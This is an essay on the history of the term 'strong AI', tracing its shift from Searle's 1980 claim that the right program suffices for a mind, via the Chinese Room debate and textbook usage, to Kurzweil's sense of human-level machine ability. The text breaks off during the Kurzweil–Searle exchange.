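# How "strong AI" changed from a claim about minds to a claim about ability

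## What Searle meant by strong AI in 1980

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. By the early 2000s the inventor Ray Kurzweil and other futurists were using it for machines with at least human-level ability, and many journalists and reference works came to do the same.

The older meaning of "strong AI" (the mind sense) concerns whether a machine understands anything it processes. The newer meaning (the ability sense) concerns whether a machine can do intellectual work as well as people can, with or without understanding. Searle's best-known argument depends on the possibility that a machine could have this ability and still understand nothing.

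### The thesis and the program behind it

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of the psychological and philosophical significance of computer simulations of human thinking. Under weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, the computer is a very powerful tool for studying the mind. It lets psychologists state their hypotheses more rigorously and test them more precisely, without having to suppose that the machine thinks. Under strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and it literally understands things.

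Strong AI also held that, because the programmed computer has cognitive states, its program is itself an explanation of human cognition and not just an aid to testing explanations. Searle directed his paper at both claims and said that he had no objection to weak AI, at least in that article. Van Gulick (1998), in *Chinese room argument*, keeps only the first claim, defining strong AI as the view that instantiating (running) a program is enough for having mental states with content.

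Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to simulate how people understand stories. For example, a man in a story orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate it will answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's machines could give the same answer because they had a "representation" of what people ordinarily know about restaurants. Searle later recalled that he thought of his objection while reading about this work on a flight to New Haven, where he was due to lecture.

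Some AI researchers did hold the thesis, though the name "strong AI" came from Searle, who opposed it. He ascribed it to "partisans of strong AI" and added in a note that he was not saying Schank himself was one. Schank had come close, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as writing in 1978 that his program SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". One could read that as figurative, the way an engineer might say that a printer "wants" paper. It is harder to read Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that way. According to Searle, these two pioneers of AI research claimed that computers understand in exactly the sense that human beings do.

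The definition does not set a level of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what had happened in a restaurant. That performance is weak by any general standard. Yet if one of these programs had literally understood its stories just by running, Searle would have had to concede the point about understanding.

### Three ideas in the background

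Searle argues that programs lack intentionality, the property some mental states have of being about something. This technical term has little to do with intending. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Searle contrasts such states with undirected anxiety, which is not about anything in particular.

Searle was attacking functionalism, the theory that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does, much as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is made of wood or iron. On this view, a creature with no neurons could feel pain if something in it played the part that pain plays in us. The computational version of functionalism takes that part to be a role in information processing, which leads easily to strong AI. If the right processing is all there is to a mind, then anything that runs the right program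 has one, whatever its hardware. Searle summarized this view, which he meant to refute, as the equation "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware".

The Turing test links thought to behaviour. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an interview in which a questioner puts written questions to a person and a computer without knowing which is which. Turing held that if the questioner cannot tell them apart, we should grant that the computer thinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reads this as a modest claim about evidence, since Turing offered no theory of what thought is. Searle wanted a case in which this evidence is perfect but no thought is present.

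### The Chinese Room

Searle asked what it would be like if his own mind worked on the principles that, according to the theory, all minds work on. So he imagined himself in the computer's place.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow these rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions", or that they call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules a "program". In effect, he does the job of the processor in Schank's machine.

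Searle then supposes that he eventually becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. As a control, the same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English reader would. His answers in the two languages seem equally good to the people outside, but he understands the English sentences, while in Chinese he only moves shapes about.

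The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning as a short refutation, which in slightly plainer words runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is some program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion is that running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding. This applies however good the program is, because step 2 is meant to hold for any program. Searle argues that a program has "a syntax but no semantics". It specifies what to do with symbols according to their form, and their form does not fix what they are about. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" does not understand that "4" means 4.

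Searle argued more cautiously against the other half of strong AI, the claim that programs explain human understanding. He admitted that he had not disproved the idea that people who read English are also manipulating formal symbols, only more of them. But he said that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it, and that the Chinese room example makes it look incredible. This is a weaker result than his conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding, and the fame of the example has tended to hide the difference.

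### The systems reply

Before Searle published the example, he tried it out on AI researchers, who disagreed about what was wrong with it. The objection that matters most here is the systems reply, which Searle credits to Berkeley. According to this reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper for his calculations and stores of Chinese symbols, and the whole system does understand. Later defenders compared this to a person, who understands things even though no single neuron does.

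Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head, perhaps outdoors instead of in the room. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand it either, since it is just a part of him. He added that the reply would also imply that a stomach understands, which nobody believes, because a stomach takes something in, transforms it and puts something out, and at some level of description it runs a program.

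Critics attack the step from "he does not understand" to "nothing in him does". The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block both say that a man who had memorised the program would resemble a case of multiple personality, with two minds in one head and neither aware of what the other knows. In an example from Cole, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will not give Searle's height or say what he ate, because his memories, beliefs and tastes have no influence on them. Anyone who understands the questions would therefore be someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is poor evidence that nobody does.

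This seems a fair objection to the argument as Searle first stated it. But the critics have shown only that a second mind might be present for all the man can tell, not that one is. Searle complains that they beg the question by insisting that the system must understand because it answers so well. His complaint keeps some force against anyone who has no independent reason to believe in functionalism. Whether people find the second mind unsurprising or absurd depends on whether they already believe in functionalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the whole debate inconclusive.

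### What Searle granted to machines

Nothing in this argument limits what computers can do. Searle stipulates that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument would be much weaker without that stipulation, because a room that gave clumsy answers would only show that clumsy programs do not understand. Searle says explicitly that a system could match people at some kind of task and still have no intentionality, and his everyday example is the adding machine on his desk.

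Searle assumed for the sake of argument that someone could write the program for the Chinese room, so his paper does not support optimism about AI's abilities. Because he granted this, later progress in AI does not by itself refute him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could write college-level essays and pass professional entrance exams. Searle had already allowed for such performance, but he disagreed with the view that it proves understanding.

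Searle accepted that machines can think, though people often take him to deny it. Near the end of the paper he says that a machine could obviously think, because "We are precisely such machines". He says a man-made machine could think too, if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, perhaps with quite different chemistry. He even allows that a digital computer could think, because a human brain is a digital computer under some description, as everything is. He denies only that something could think *solely* by virtue of running the right program.

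Searle took the mind to be a biological product, like milk. A computer model of lactation produces no milk and a model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so he saw no reason to expect a model of understanding to understand. He thought a thinking machine would need whatever causal powers brains have, and he left it to science to find out what these are. This is why he wrote in the abstract that strong AI is "not about machines but about programs".

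Searle defended his definition of strong AI in the same paper that introduced it. Some researchers at Berkeley had told him that if programs turned out not to be enough, engineers would one day build devices with the right causal powers, and that this would be artificial intelligence too. Searle did not dispute this, but he objected that the reply "trivializes the project of strong artificial intelligence" by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. Strong AI interested him because it was a precise thesis, that mental processes are computations over formal symbols, and his objections no longer applied once someone changed that thesis.

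### Minds and abilities in one table

Having a mind and having human-level ability are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The entries below follow Searle's own judgements.

| | Human-level ability | Less than human-level ability |
|---|---|---|
| Has a mind | A human being | A dog |
| Has no mind | A robot that behaves just like a person but only runs a program | A thermostat |

The robot comes from another objection that Searle discussed. It has a computer in its skull, programmed with all the synapses of a human brain, and its whole behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he thought that once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". The robot fits the cell better than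 the Chinese Room does, because the room matches people only at answering written questions.

Searle held that we attribute minds to dogs because we cannot make sense of their behavior otherwise and because they are made of stuff similar to our own. He discussed thermostats because the AI pioneer John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought any theory with that consequence was self-refuting, since the study of the mind was supposed to explain how minds differ from thermostats.

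Other people would fill in the table differently. A functionalist would move the robot up a row if its program has the right organisation, and someone who takes McCarthy literally would move the thermostat up too. Arguments about the mind can only move an entry up or down, and moving one to the left requires building a more capable machine. Strong AI in the mind sense is the claim that the right program alone puts a machine in the top row. In the ability sense, a machine is strong AI if it belongs in the left-hand column, whichever row it is in.

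The columns are crude because ability has both breadth and depth. Narrow AI handles a defined task or set of tasks, such as playing chess, however well it does them. Human-level AI is about as capable as a typical human across intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can handle a broad range of tasks, and writers often take it to cover every intellectual task a human can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes one definition that places it at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

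The breadth and depth of a system's abilities can vary independently. A chess program may beat every living player and be useless for anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework separates breadth from depth for this reason. The framework's levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman", and each can apply to a narrow or a general system. Neither scale measures understanding in Searle's sense.

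Some recent writers carefully distinguish strong AI from AGI. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) warns that AGI is "fundamentally different from Strong AI", since strong AI would have real mental states, including consciousness. But the same passage also describes strong AI as a "very powerful intelligence". This description combines a mind with great ability, as in the top left cell of the table, whereas Searle required only a mind.

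## How the wording allowed a second meaning

Searle's 1980 definition excluded the ability sense, but his name for the thesis allowed it. Readers cannot tell from the words "strong AI" whether they refer to a belief, a research project or a machine, or what is strong about it. Searle also contrasted the term with "weak AI", so each time later writers changed what they meant by "weak", they also changed what "strong" meant beyond that.

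### From a thesis to a machine

People have used "strong AI" to mean a thesis, a project and a kind of machine. The first shift away from the thesis is in Searle's own paper. The body of the paper defines strong AI as the view that the right program is enough for a mind. The abstract, though, uses the term for a project, "Any attempt literally to create intentionality artificially (strong AI)". Searle says such an attempt could not succeed just by designing programs and would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain.

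That parenthesis applies the term to an attempt to create intentionality instead of a thesis. If Searle is right, the thesis is false, but the attempt might still succeed if engineers stopped relying on programs and built something with the brain's causal powers. This is close to the redefinition he complained about in the same paper, when researchers at Berkeley proposed to count any artificially produced cognition as artificial intelligence. He was probably just compressing his argument for the abstract, and the attempt he had in mind was still to make a mind. But anyone who first met the term there could reasonably take strong AI to be a goal.

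Ten years later, in the popular article *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) used the term in both ways. He introduced strong and weak AI as two "approaches" among researchers, then counted strong AI among "theories of the mind". Later philosophical writing often describes strong AI only as a goal. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes Searle's strong AI as a research project that "has as a goal to create thinking agents", and in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) strong AI "seeks to" realise mental states in computers. This is still the mind sense, because the goal is to create mental states. But a project can be closer to or further from completion, and it makes sense to ask whether anyone has achieved it yet.

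A single citation shows how "strong AI" went from naming a project to naming a machine. In 2018 Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu wrote, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, that strong AI "seeks to create" artificial persons with all our "mental powers", including phenomenal consciousness (the felt quality of experience). *Conscious AI* (2021) cites them when it defines strong AI as "intelligent machines that actually possess all mental and comparable physical capabilities of humans". This definition drops "seeks to create", so strong AI is now the machines themselves. It also replaces "mental powers" with "capabilities" and includes physical ones.

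The 2021 list still includes consciousness, but it also requires ability, which Searle never did. By his definition, Schank's restaurant programs could have shown that strong AI was true without having all our mental powers. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu had already introduced most of the ability requirement.

English grammar made it easy for "strong AI" to go from naming a view to naming a machine. "AI" can be the name of a field, as in "she works in AI", or of a thing, as in "an AI". With an article in front, "strong AI" also names a thing. *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the phrase "a strong AI as described by John Searle" and the plural "strong AIs", although Searle was describing a view that people held. According to one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, "a strong AI would have to be conscious".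 *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (2026) quotes Searle's definition at length, yet its title applies his phrase to robots. Once "strong AI" names a machine, people can ask when it will arrive and how good it will be, questions that make no sense for a thesis.

### What the word "strong" measured

In philosophy, one claim is stronger than another if it asserts more. "Every shop in the street is shut" is stronger than "the bakery is shut". Searle's strong AI is strong in this sense because it asserts more than that computers help us study the mind. Similarly, "cautious" AI, his other name for weak AI, describes the caution of the people who hold the view, not the machine. In 1990 Searle asked readers to see "just how bold an approach strong AI is".

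Searle also wrote that strong AI claims computers with the right programs "must be thinking because that is all there is to thinking", not just that they might be thinking, for all we know. The Chinese Room would not refute the weaker claim, because it is an argument about whether running a program guarantees thinking.

If "a strong AI" is a machine rather than a claim, "strong" can't mean that it asserts more, and the obvious alternative is that it is powerful. In *Against Strong AI*, an undated video talk, Tim Tyler tells a story about how people arrived at this meaning. Outsiders overheard experts discussing the strong AI hypothesis and could make little sense of it. To them, a machine that acted as if it was thinking was thinking, so they saw no further question about whether it really thought. But they could tell that enthusiasts called the machines "strong" and sceptics called them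 "weak", and they concluded that the words described what the machines could do. According to Tyler, the new usage "made just enough sense to catch on" and eventually eclipsed Searle's.

This is a conjecture. Tyler names nobody who misheard the debate, gives no dates or counts of how people used the phrase, and cites only Wikipedia's article on strong AI. He is also unreliable about the original meaning. He credits Searle with a "weak AI hypothesis" that machines only act as though they think, which is closer to a later textbook version than to the weak AI of 1980. He also thinks Searle recommended the weak hypothesis because it was more conservative, but Searle argued that strong AI was false and offered a counterexample.

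Even people who understood Searle's argument could use "strong AI" in the new way. The 2017 paper on emotion models refers to "strong AIs" while explaining the Chinese Room, so its author knew what Searle had argued. Tyler's central observation still seems right insofar as "strong" moved from describing hypotheses to describing machines, whatever the cause. He calls "strong" a dreadful synonym for "smart", but English speakers already call a good chess player strong, so the new use was close to an existing one.

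Searle denied that better performance brings a program closer to having a mind. He ended the 1990 article with a comparison from American football, writing that nobody should picture the computer as stuck at the 40-yard line with the rest of the field still to cover, because it "doesn't even get started". In the ability sense, however, a machine that performs better is closer to being strong AI.

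### What "weak" came to mean

In 1990, Searle explained weak AI as the view that computer models are useful for studying the mind in the same way that they are useful for studying the weather, economics or molecular biology. Someone can hold this view without claiming anything about how much machines will be able to do. Strong AI adds the claim that the model of a mind is itself a mind.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, recasts weak and strong AI as two hypotheses. Chapter 26 of the 2003 edition, *Philosophical Foundations*, defines the weak AI hypothesis as the assertion that machines could act intelligently, or, "perhaps better", act as if they were intelligent. The strong AI hypothesis is the assertion that machines that do so are "actually thinking (as opposed to simulating thinking)". The chapter attributes both hypotheses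 to philosophers.

Someone could accept one kind of weak AI and reject the other. A machine that plays superb chess by brute calculation acts intelligently, but psychologists may learn very little from it about how people play. They might learn a great deal from a computer model of human memory, even if no machine ever acts intelligently at every kind of task.

The new meaning of "weak" also changed the meaning of "strong". Russell and Norvig's strong hypothesis is about machines that already act intelligently, so the question about the mind arises only for machines with that ability. The hypothesis also no longer mentions a program, as Searle's did. If engineers built a brain out of artificial neurons, and it both acted intelligently and really thought, that would support the strong hypothesis as Russell and Norvig first state it. Searle could welcome that result too, since he never denied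 that a machine with the right causal powers would think. Twelve pages later, when they discuss the Chinese Room, Russell and Norvig return to Searle's version and describe strong AI as the claim that the right sort of program "necessarily results in a mind", without mentioning the difference.

According to Russell and Norvig, most people in the field simply assume that the weak hypothesis is true, and as long as their programs work, they "don't care about the strong AI hypothesis". If that is true of the field, the people who built AI systems had no use for "strong AI" as a claim about minds, and a new meaning would have faced little competition from the old one among them.

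"Weak" is an odd word for what the textbook's weak hypothesis covers. Under that heading, Russell and Norvig discuss whether a machine could ever have a sense of humour, learn from experience, fall in love or do something really new, all from a list by Turing. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mention an even more demanding version, in which weak AI aims to build machines that pass the Total Turing Test. Such a machine must pass for a human in everything people do, including throwing a baseball, eating and teaching a class. It would be strong AI in the ability sense. So the mindless robot in Searle's 1980 paper can be a complete success for weak AI when the terms are about minds, and an example of strong AI when they are about ability.

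"Weak" then came to mean "narrow". An undated course text from the Open University may show how the two ideas became linked. It describes weak AI, roughly as Searle did, as building simulations that give some insight into the mind, and adds that each simulation "might be quite narrow in scope", good at chess but useless at checkers or medical diagnosis. In this account, a weak AI system may be narrow but doesn't have to be. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) defines weak AI by its narrowness, as AI that solves specific problems when a human programmer provides the context. It uses "strong AI" as another name for artificial general intelligence, which aims at human-like "flexibility, understanding, and creativity".

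That phrase still includes understanding, but as one capability among several. Undated lecture notes from Simon Fraser University omit it, defining a strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do and a weak AI as one that can do *something* as well as a human or better.

No source documents why people began to treat "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms. A likely reason is that the AI programs they knew were narrow and few people thought these programs had minds, so both words fitted the same machines. If "weak AI" means a machine that can do one thing, then "strong AI" has to mean a machine that can do many, and neither term is about minds any more. Some teachers now try to separate the two contrasts. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* expects students to distinguish narrow from general AI and to explain how that differs from the philosophical debate about weak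 and strong AI.

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2021) reportedly has both meanings on page 981. It keeps the two hypotheses, though the strong one is now that the machines are "consciously" thinking, and it adds that "strong AI" is also used for human-level or general AI. Russell and Norvig's aim had hardly changed since 2003, when they wanted programs that behaved intelligently and did not mind whether other people called the result real or a simulation. On page 986 of the 2021 edition they state the same aim, and say they are not equipped to take on the project of making a machine conscious in exactly the way humans are.

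### Inputs, outputs and functionalism

Searle later added behaviour to his definition of strong AI. In 1980 he referred only to an appropriately programmed computer. In 1990 he wrote that AI researchers believed they were creating minds by designing "the right programs with the right inputs and outputs". In a fuller version, if a computer runs the right program and its inputs and outputs are also right, that is enough to give it a mind "in exactly the same sense human beings have minds". The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted this version in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), and Searle used it in *Mind, Language and Society* (1999).

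People can see a computer's outputs, so the formula gives them something to check. It does not require human-level outputs, since the right outputs for a dog's mind would presumably be a dog's. But Searle's best-known example was a program whose Chinese is as good as a native speaker's, so a reader could easily take "right" to mean "as good as ours". Russell and Norvig went further in 2003, when their summary of the Chinese Room explained running the appropriate program as "having the right outputs". These are different, because two programs can produce the same outputs in quite different ways.

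Functionalists care about how a system gets from input to output, because they define a mental state by the part it plays between the two. Searle came to identify strong AI with the computer version of functionalism, which he called "computer functionalism" in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), crediting the term to Dennett. This name was much less open to a second meaning than "strong AI", because nobody would talk about building "a computer functionalism". The link to functionalism also helps to explain why many people in AI saw little point in keeping the two senses of "strong AI" apart.

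In the brain prosthesis thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons in someone's brain, one at a time, with electronic devices that copy exactly what each neuron does. By stipulation, the person's behaviour never changes, so their ability stays the same and the only open question is what happens to their mind. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher and functionalist, was convinced that his consciousness would be unaffected. Searle was equally convinced that his own would shrink to nothing. He imagined trying to cry out that he was going blind while his voice calmly reported a red object in front of him.

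Moravec thought that engineers who rebuilt all the abilities in this way would also have rebuilt the mind, so he would not need a separate word for the second achievement. Searle would need one, because he thought a machine could have the abilities without having a mind.

Russell and Norvig lean towards Moravec's view, though they admit they cannot rule out the alternative. If someone asked the patient how he felt after his last neuron was replaced, he would say that he felt fine, and that he was a bit surprised because he used to believe Searle. Something in the electronic brain must explain that answer, and since that brain has the same functional properties as the original, the same explanation must apply to an ordinary patient. So either consciousness still affects behaviour in the electronic brain, or it has no effect on behaviour even in a normal one. The second option is coherent,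 but it makes consciousness a by-product that never causes anyone to say anything, including that they are conscious.

Some popular accounts take for granted the functionalist's step from function to consciousness. According to the Brighton Journal's *Weekend Feature-The hardest part of creating conscious*, "the task of producing a strong AI is merely a technical challenge" for a functionalist, because if we can create a system that functions like us, we can be confident that it is conscious like us. "A strong AI" here still means a conscious machine, but the only task left is to engineer one that functions properly.

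Even for a functionalist, the two senses are not quite the same. The philosopher Patricia Churchland pointed out that if neuron-by-neuron replacement preserves consciousness, the same reasoning seems to apply to larger and larger parts, until the whole brain is replaced with an enormous lookup table that pairs every possible input with an output. Many people, including Turing, have found it hard to believe that a lookup table could be conscious. A functionalist can share that doubt, because the table would match a person's performance without matching the organisation behind it. A functionalist can also grant that a dog has a mind without expecting it to do a person's work. So a functionalist can infer a mind from ability only in machines whose inner workings resemble ours closely enough, and cannot infer ability from having a mind.

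### Philosophical use from 1980 to 2000

Philosophers kept using "strong AI" for the claim about minds through these two decades, at least in the debates that Searle started. His 1990 article in *Scientific American* appeared beside a reply by Patricia and Paul Churchland, and neither side's case depended on how much a computer can do. The Churchlands argued that Searle's intuition about the Chinese Room proved nothing. Someone who waved a bar magnet in a dark room would see no light, they said, and might conclude that light could not be electromagnetic radiation, although it is. In the same way, symbol manipulation might turn out to constitute meaning even if nobody can see how it does so in the Chinese Room. Searle answered that physicists had found out how electromagnetic radiation causes the effects of light, whereas formal symbols, considered simply as symbols, have no physical powers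 to discover.

Strong AI was still a claim about minds when Searle extended his argument to neural networks, in which many simple units work at once. He replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit. He thought the gym as a whole would have no way to learn what the symbols mean, and concluded that the argument refutes "strong AI in any form". In 1998 Van Gulick's reference entry still defined strong AI by what running a program is enough for. This is evidence of how philosophers and some of their readers used the phrase, but it doesn't show what engineers or science-fiction fans meant by it in the same years.

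The physicist Roger Penrose took the term to a wider public with *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe as an attack on "Strong" AI. Penrose built on an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas made in the 1960s. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains a true sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a person can see that this sentence is true, while a machine, being a formal system, cannot establish it. If he was right, people can do something that no program can.

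That is a claim about ability, although the thesis Penrose was attacking is about minds. Searle's argument did not depend on such a limit, since he had allowed that a program's answers might be as good as a person's. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu discuss the argument from Gödel as a case against strong AI, while Russell and Norvig put it under weak AI, among the supposed reasons why machines could not act intelligently. Russell and Norvig reject it partly because nobody has shown that human mathematicians are free of similar limits. As an example of human error, they cite Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which was widely accepted until Percy Heawood found a flaw in it eleven years later.

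## How Kurzweil came to use strong AI for human-level ability

By September 2002 Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" to mean human-level intelligence in a machine, as he explained in a reply to the technology magazine *Red Herring*. He gave a similar definition in *Forbes* in 2005 and took the term to a conference of AI researchers in 2006. His definitions left out minds and understanding, although he did think that computers would have minds and had argued about it with Searle in print in 1999. So he knew the Chinese Room well by the time he was using Searle's phrase in the new way.

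Other futurists were writing about machines as capable as people in the 1990s, and some of them may have called such machines strong AI before Kurzweil did.

### The idea before the phrase

Kurzweil contrasted narrow machines with human intelligence long before the *Forbes* essay. In a 1991 interview with the trade paper *Computerworld*, revisited in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*, he said that people in his field were creating systems that could emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". He defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources effectively through abstract reasoning, recognising patterns, and solving problems in a limited time. He said people probably devote 80% to 90% of their brains to recognising patterns and acquiring skills.

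Everything in that definition is something a system does, so a machine could meet it without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, was subtitled *When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*. Searle criticized it harshly that April in a *New York Review of Books* review titled "I Married a Computer", and in May the magazine printed a letter from Kurzweil with Searle's reply. Kurzweil ended his letter by predicting that "nonbiological entities", which so far had many narrowly focused skills, would expand vastly in the breadth, depth and subtlety of their intelligence and creativity. This is close to the contrast Kurzweil drew in 2005 between narrow and strong AI, though neither man used the phrase "strong AI" in these letters.

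Kurzweil could have used "strong AI" in Searle's sense, because he believed the thesis it named. Searle's reply quotes a line about the future of human beings from Kurzweil's 1999 book: "We will be software, not hardware". If a person can go on existing as software, then running the right program must be enough for having a mind, which is what Searle meant by strong AI.

Two years later, in his 2001 Edge essay *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil announced a forthcoming collection with the phrase in its subtitle, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*. His chapter answering Searle was to be called "Locked in his Chinese Room". The collection came out in 2002, the same year as the *Red Herring* reply, so Kurzweil's name was attached to both meanings within about a year. The subtitle fits the mind sense, because strong AI there is something that Searle criticises,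 while the *Red Herring* reply uses the phrase to mean human-level intelligence in a machine.

### Strong AI and narrow AI

Kurzweil's clearest definition of strong AI comes from a short essay in *Forbes* in August 2005, a month before his next book came out. Treder (2005) quoted it at length in *Advanced Human Intelligence*. Kurzweil wrote that AI was already used throughout the economy to route emails and phone calls, diagnose heart disease, land aeroplanes and make investment decisions for funds worth about a trillion dollars. He called this "narrow" AI, or "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". He defined strong AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence".

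Searle used "strong AI" and "weak AI" for two views about computers, whereas Kurzweil uses "strong AI" and "narrow AI" for two kinds of machine that differ in how much they can do. Narrow AI can be extremely good at its task, and a program that flies an aeroplane better than a pilot is not weak in any ordinary sense. This may be why Kurzweil preferred "narrow" to "weak", although he doesn't explain the choice.

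Kurzweil's pair, "strong" and "narrow", is mismatched, because the opposite of "narrow" is "broad" or "general". His use of "strong" makes sense as a holdover from Searle's pair, "strong" and "weak", with "narrow" replacing "weak". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was among those who objected to Kurzweil's term.

Kurzweil presented both definitions as his own. He introduced narrow AI with "what I define as" and strong AI with "which I describe as", and he put both adjectives in quotation marks. In the passages that Treder quotes, he doesn't mention Searle or tell *Forbes* readers that "strong AI" had an older meaning.

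He then asked when strong AI would arrive, and started with the hardware. He estimated that a computer would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second to match the function of all the brain's regions. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer of the time, could do 100 trillion, or a hundredth of that. He worked out from the semiconductor industry's projections that a computer with the full speed needed would cost $1,000 by around 2020.

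Kurzweil thought that the controversy had moved on to algorithms and that engineers would find these by reverse-engineering the brain, according to Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a digest of the essay on his own website. He said that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling each year. Researchers already had mathematical models and simulations of a few dozen regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He concluded that they would have effective models of most of the brain in two decades.

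The thesis Searle called strong AI has no hardware requirements, because if running the right program is enough to produce a mind, the speed of the computer doesn't matter. Kurzweil defined strong AI as human-level ability, which let him specify what it would require and predict when it would arrive.

Kurzweil's next book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), puts strong AI and consciousness under separate headings, whereas Searle had treated strong AI and the question of whether a computer can be conscious as one subject. Strong AI appears in a chapter on three technological revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The part on robotics, titled "Robotics: Strong AI", begins with a section on "Runaway AI", goes on to chess programs and a "Narrow AI Sampler" with examples from medicine, finance and the military, and ends with a section called "Strong AI". A later chapter discusses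 protection from "unfriendly" strong AI. Consciousness has its own section two chapters after the one on robotics, and the Chinese Room appears two chapters after that, among the replies to critics, under the question "Can a Computer Be Conscious?"

### Matching people or exceeding them

In July 2006 Kurzweil gave a paper at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the summer workshop that gave AI its name. The paper's summary describes strong AI as exceeding human intelligence. In 2002 Kurzweil had required only human-level intelligence, and in *Forbes* he had asked for its "full range", which a machine could have without being better than people at anything. The summary may be an editor's work, so it is weaker evidence of his own usage than the *Forbes* essay, where he defined the term in his own words. But he had long used both thresholds. The subtitle of his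 1999 book refers to computers exceeding human intelligence, while the jacket of *The Singularity Is Near* says the same book argued that computers would "rival" human intelligence.

Kurzweil probably saw little difference between matching human ability and exceeding it. In the *Forbes* essay he pointed out that machines were already far better than people at logical analysis and at searching vast databases. If engineers gave such a machine all the human abilities it still lacked, it would be better than people overall from the start. In the 1999 letter, he likewise expected engineers to re-create the brain's processes "and then vastly extend" them. On this view, machines would match people exactly only briefly, if at all.

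Someone who doubts that forecast has to distinguish the two thresholds. A machine that equals a typical person at every intellectual task, but is better at none, would be strong AI by the 2002 definition but not by the 2006 one. A date for meeting the 2002 definition therefore doesn't give a date for meeting the 2006 one, unless the forecaster also explains how long the step between them would take.

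At least one early reader moved directly from human-level ability to superintelligence. Treder, a writer on nanotechnology, quoted the definition about the full range of human intelligence and added that new manufacturing methods might bring the computing power sooner. He then wrote, "But there is another type of superintelligence to be considered", meaning people working closely with computers. The word "another" implies that he already counted strong AI as superintelligence, though the definition he had just quoted requires only a human range of abilities.

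Treder then quoted a 1993 essay in which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge drew a similar contrast between building intelligent machines and amplifying human intelligence. In that passage, Vinge calls the first option "an AI project" for creating "superhumanly intelligent beings". He sets the higher threshold but doesn't use the word "strong".

More recently Kurzweil has called the lower threshold AGI. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates from 2022 to 2025, he recalls that in 1999 he predicted "human-level intelligence by 2029". He says that Stanford organised a conference about the prediction in 2000, and that about 80% of the several hundred experts there agreed that "we would reach AGI" but thought it would take a hundred years. This is his own recollection, more than twenty years later, but it shows that he treats human-level intelligence and AGI as the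 same target, much as he treated human-level intelligence and strong AI in 2002.

### The argument with Searle

Kurzweil's 1999 letter shows most clearly why he connected ability with mind. He began by accusing Searle of circular reasoning. In Kurzweil's version of the argument, Searle says that the man in the Chinese Room understands nothing because he is "just a computer", and then concludes that computers understand nothing. Searle replied that this misrepresented his argument, and he was right, since the man fails to understand Chinese simply because he has never learned it.

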